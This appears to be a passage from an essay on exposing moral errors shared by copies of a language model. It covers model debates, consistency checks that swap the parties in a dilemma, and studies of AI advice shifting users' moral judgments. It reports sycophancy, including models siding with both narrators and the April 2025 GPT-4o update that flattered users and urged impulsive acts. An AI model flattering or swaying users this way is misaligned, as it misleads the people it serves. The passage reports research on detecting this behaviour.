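Those results come from questions with right answers, and models seem to differ more on contested moral questions. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 Reddit dilemmas, with five possible verdicts for each. Before any discussion, GPT and Claude chose the same verdict 66% of the time, and the other two pairs did so about 53% of the time. GPT cleared the narrator in about 80% of cases, while Gemini did so in about half and blamed the narrator alone in about a third.

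This is far more disagreement than Machidon and colleagues found between leading models in their short scenarios. Much of the difference comes from the dilemmas, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen selected the 1,000 cases that had most divided Reddit users, out of more than 3,000. They also offered five verdicts, which leaves more room to disagree.

When two models disagreed, each read the other's explanation and could change its verdict, for up to four rounds in total. GPT changed its first verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of all the dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. GPT and Gemini first disagreed and then agreed in 29% of cases, almost always because Gemini changed its verdict. In another 17%, they never agreed.

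The first round is therefore the most informative for exposing an error, because a model can prevail in later rounds by persisting, even if it is wrong. The order of answers also matters. When the models answered in turn, GPT and Gemini conformed much more than Claude to the verdicts already given, even though GPT had tended to keep its own verdict when both models answered at once. To find out whether three models disagree, it is better to ask each one separately and keep the first answers.

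### Which dissent is independent

An objection is evidence that a verdict is wrong only if it is more likely to be raised when the verdict is wrong than when it is right. A copy told to attack debtors' prisons would have attacked their abolition just as readily if told to, so readers can check its arguments but learn nothing from the fact that it objected. The same is true of a copy that holds an assigned position because it was prompted to be stubborn. If a copy objects without any such instruction, its objection may be informative, but the same objection from a second copy adds little.

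Models from different companies partly pass the test. They are most likely to disagree where people are already divided, as in the Reddit dilemmas. They probably offer the least protection against an error that most of their shared training data presents as obviously right, which is where an outside objection would be most valuable. No study here measured how often models share a serious moral error, so the 60% figure for multiple-choice questions is only a rough guide.

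People are still the most independent source of dissent in these studies. Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models matched the human majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time. But in scenarios about duties, the principles that people and models cited for calling something wrong overlapped by only 0.235. Part of that gap comes from differences among people themselves, which can help in finding objections the models have missed.

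People's independence isn't guaranteed either, because models learn from human writing and people consult models. Spiro looked for models' influence on people in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than the eventual outcomes could explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, so other people may defer more. If Reddit users took their moral reasons from a few models, the value profiles that Russo and colleagues draw from Reddit comments would become narrower too.

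## Why a justification repeated by every copy may be easier to test and refute

Critics of slavery had to answer Thornwell's theology, Nott's biology and Fitzhugh's economics separately, and a good reply to one was often useless against the others. If every copy of a model defends debtors' prisons by saying that lenders would otherwise refuse to lend to the poor, critics have only one argument to answer. The uniformity in step 4 might then make an error easier to expose, contrary to the conclusion in step 5.

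The argument about lenders depends on three premises:

1. Lenders would refuse the poor if they couldn't have defaulters jailed.
2. The poor would lose more by being unable to borrow than they lose through the prisons.
3. A government may jail people who can't pay if doing so makes the poor better off overall.

Evidence about lending can test the first premise, and economists can try to estimate the losses in the second. No data will settle the third, but a critic can check whether the model applies the same principle elsewhere, for example by asking it whether a hospital may detain patients who can't pay if that keeps it open for other poor people. If any premise is false, the argument fails in every session that uses it, whereas among a thousand human defenders, a false premise would undermine only the arguments that relied on it.

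A model might replace a refuted reason and keep its verdict, as many defenders of white supremacy did after the Civil War, but a tester can measure how often it does so. She can start a thousand new sessions, put the refutation in each prompt, and count how many still accept debtors' prisons. If 990 do, each for some other reason, the verdict probably never depended on the argument about lenders. This is Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test for rationalization, which is hard to apply to people because nobody can return a person to an earlier state and remove one of his reasons.

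Testers can also change a single detail and start again. Copies that share no memories have no earlier verdict to stay consistent with, unlike the participants in Uhlmann and colleagues' experiments. Running many sessions also makes small biases measurable. If a model accepts an action about half the time, two sets of 100 sessions will often differ by seven percentage points by chance. With 10,000 sessions in each set, the typical chance difference is 0.7 points, so a real difference of three points would be obvious.

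### How a consistency check works

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how people could find mistakes in a model that is better than any of them at a task. Their answer was to look for sets of answers that can't all be right. A tester needs a rule of this form, where x₁ and x₂ are questions and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the model's answers:

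if P(x₁, x₂), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If two questions are related by P, their correct answers must be related by Q. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage (P), so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it (Q). If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester doesn't know which.

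The method works even on Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than people do. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Rotating or mirroring 200,000 such positions changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of cases. A beginner who would lose every game to Leela can see that such a change is a mistake. When Fluri and colleagues searched for failures instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

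They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but would have granted it to someone with a *worse* record. Lawyers may disagree about which of these suspects deserved bail, but they can agree that an extra crime is no reason to release someone.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules and measured each violation by how much a gambler could profit from it. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, someone who bets against both at those odds makes money whoever wins. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, and for some rules the correlation exceeded 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a forecaster to obey particular rules, it became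 no better at obeying others and no more accurate. Consistency is therefore a weaker sign of accuracy in a model tuned to be consistent, as the training experiment with literary dilemmas also suggested.

### Swapping the parties in a moral dilemma

A moral check can work the same way. Suppose a carpenter falls ill and can't pay his landlord $5,000 in rent, and a tester asks whether a court should jail him for three months. In a second version, the landlord falls ill and can't pay the carpenter $5,000 for repairs. The sum, the illness, the sentence and the number of children are the same in both versions. The tester's rule is that a person's occupation shouldn't decide whether he goes to prison for debt, so the verdicts should match. She asks each version in 1,000 new sessions. The table shows three results she might get.

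| Sessions that jail the carpenter | Sessions that jail the landlord | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | The model fails the check. |
| 95% | 95% | The model passes. |
| 2% | 2% | The model passes. |

The failure in the first row shows that many of the verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. A developer who cared only about consistency could fix the failure by making the model choose jail for more landlords.

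Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a swap like this on recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They took 1,000 conflicts from Reddit and paired each with a version told from the other side. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The models had to say whether the narrator was at fault, and one cleared both the teenager and the mother. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of the conflicts when the researchers used its API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model.

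Some of these pairs may be defensible. A model with only two possible answers has to clear both narrators if it finds nobody at fault. Retelling a story can also change the facts. The mother's version, for example, adds that her night out was "much-needed". But Reddit users had blamed one side in the original conflicts, so it is unlikely that both narrators were blameless in four out of five.

Klem and Peters repeated each question three times in the companies' consumer apps. A pair produced the same result all three times in 91.4% of cases. Someone who only repeated a question would therefore have seen mostly agreement, but swapping the narrator revealed the problem.

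Once testers have found such a fault, developers can try to reduce it in every copy at once. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that adding four carefully chosen example answers to the prompt lowered the rate at which a small model sided with both narrators from 45.3% to 26.8%. Four randomly chosen examples did not lower the rate.

Another check keeps the people the same and changes what happens by default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for the driver's permission, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times, neither giving permission nor objecting, lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. Across 218 dilemmas, eight models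 answered "no" to both versions at rates from 6% to 55%.

Psychologists call this preference for doing nothing omission bias and have documented it in people for decades. The dilemmas probably make the bias look more common in models than it is, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which AI personas representing different ethical theories disagreed. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these dilemmas and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones. Some philosophers would deny that answering "no" twice is a mistake, since they think causing a death is worse than allowing one.

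### Errors that pass the check

The second row of the table is the most troubling for the single-target argument. If debtors' prisons are wrong, a model that jails 95% of carpenters and 95% of landlords makes a grave error in nearly every session. It still passes the check perfectly, because swapping the parties can expose favouritism between debtors but not a mistake about how to treat all of them.

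The tester also has to decide which differences are irrelevant. A slaveholder designing the check would have expected verdicts to change with the person's skin colour, and counted it as a fault when they didn't.

Tests with known answers show the same weakness. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check that extracts a procedure from a model's written reasoning, changes a quantity in the question, and tests whether the procedure predicts the model's new answer. The check supported only 95 of 579 pieces of wrong reasoning, because the model's mistakes were rarely stable. If a model applies the same wrong procedure every time, the check will support it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) finds that keeping only a model's consistent answers improves their quality but leaves most of the errors. The remaining errors are disproportionately ones the model makes every time, so asking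 again doesn't remove them.

Adding a second model helps only to a limited extent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) extends consistency checks to pairs of models and calculates a minimum rate at which they agree on something false, without needing the right answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the method cannot count cases where both models make the same mistake and each remains consistent.

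A critic can test the model's justification further by changing the subject as well as the parties. If the justification for debtors' prisons is that they help the poor to borrow, she can ask whether it also supports detaining hospital patients until they pay their bills, then whether it supports jailing tenants who fall behind on rent. Either the model's answers will contradict its principle at some point, or they will endorse worse and worse conclusions. Lincoln used this method against the argument that colour justified slavery. The method works only if the audience finds at least one of the conclusions unacceptable.

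### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, users helped expose a fault in an OpenAI model within days, after the company's own tests had missed it. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. An earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

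Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval. Training had also rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, which people sometimes give to answers that agree with them, so users' preference for agreement helped both to cause the flattery and to hide it.

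Once the update was public, everyone who used ChatGPT could observe it, and regular users could compare it with the version they knew. Anyone who doubted a complaint could test it by asking a similar question. Critics could also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy. Because OpenAI had already said flattery was bad, critics only had to convince it that the model was flattering users.

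This fault was unusually easy to recognise because most people already disapprove of flattery, at least when they notice it, and the change was sudden. The model also tended to tell users what they wanted to hear rather than repeat a single justification, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could compare their answers and find a contradiction. By contrast, if an update had made a model slightly more favourable to debtors' prisons in a country that had always had them, few users would have complained, and the developer might have had no written rule against it.

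Milder flattery has lasted much longer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models approved, on average, of the narrator's behaviour in 42% of the cases where Reddit users had judged it wrong. One narrator had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. Klem and Peters' results from late 2026 show that newer models still often side with whoever is telling the story.

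### What exposure depends on

A shared error is easier to expose if some observers don't share it, if testers can study the model as people use it, and if users' views haven't moved towards the model's. The error in the GPT-4o update met all three conditions well enough, but other errors might not.

Testers often see something different from what users see. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through an API. In their own comparison, DeepSeek sided with both narrators in 43% of conflicts in the app, about half its rate through the API. ChatGPT sided with both 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. The design can't establish what caused these differences, though the apps may add instructions to be warm. An outside tester with only API access would have overestimated how often DeepSeek sided with both narrators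 in the app and underestimated how often ChatGPT did.

The way testers ask also affects the answers they get. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models for a verdict and then an explanation, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of unaltered Reddit dilemmas. When they sent only the story, as someone seeking advice might, that fell to 9.2%. A test that demands a verdict can therefore make a model look much more willing to criticise its users than it is in ordinary conversation.

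People are also bad at reporting errors that they have benefited from or enjoyed. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have concluded that the flattering model was better.

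### How AI advice changes users' moral judgments

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the original ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and kept three answers for and three against. Each participant read one of these answers before judging a trolley problem. Participants' judgments shifted toward the advice they read. When the problem involved pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice changed which verdict the majority gave. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference, and 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without it. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly remembered the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers may be smaller.

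*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, though it did not affect every kind of decision. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterargument. That study did not compare the model's counterarguments with human ones, which might have worked just as well. A single model can have a larger effect on public opinion than a person, even if it is no more persuasive, because it can give the same advice to millions of people.

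Some of these changes last at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that followed either utilitarian principles or deontology, the view that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences. Each group moved towards its model's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.98 standard deviations in how utilitarian their judgments were and by 0.90 in how closely they followed moral rules. Two weeks later, when they judged the dilemmas alone, the differences were still 0.73 and 0.53.

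A second experiment with 274 Americans suggested that the conversations could affect people's political views, even though the models never mentioned politics. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-following model strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less likely to vote for any of 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination and firearm restrictions. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind. People in the control group didn't discuss the dilemmas with anyone, so the experiment can't show whether a human adviser would have had the same influence.

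Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, told a chatbot to argue against participants' first ratings of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. On a nine-point scale of immorality, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. The changes were still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the explanation that extreme ratings simply tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence. The study had only 53 participants, 47 of whom returned for the second visit.

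The two experiments with lasting effects used models instructed to promote a position, so they don't show how far ordinary use changes people's views. But they show how the third condition could fail. If users consult advisers who disagree, some of the shifts in their views will cancel out, but users who all consult copies of one model will tend to shift in the same direction, leaving fewer of them to object.

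### Errors the model learned from people

Models can acquire moral errors from the text they train on. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites work by Schramowski and colleagues, who found that language models contain human-like moral biases that reflect existing social norms. The first condition for exposure is the hardest to meet for such errors, because developers, testers and users may all share them and so not think to test for them. Most users would already hold the model's view, so they wouldn't need to move towards it. The model could still influence the few who had begun to doubt that view, by giving them the usual argument whenever they asked.

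Those few would also have advantages that earlier dissenters lacked. White Southerners could drive a critic out of the region and ignore what he wrote, whereas a model normally answers whoever asks. An abolitionist could have put ten thousand questions to a model trained on proslavery books and published the contradictions in its answers. Foreigners could have done the same without living among slaveholders. But the developer might block such questions or restrict access, and the critic would still need readers who cared about the contradictions.

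Consistency checks are most useful against learned errors that break a rule people accept. Someone with omission bias who sees the two versions of the deer story side by side can still notice that answering "no" to both leads to opposite results. But if the error is in the rule itself, the same checks may only make the model apply that rule more evenly. Testers in a slave society might find that their model punished runaways more harshly when the owner was rich, and correct it so that every runaway received the same punishment.
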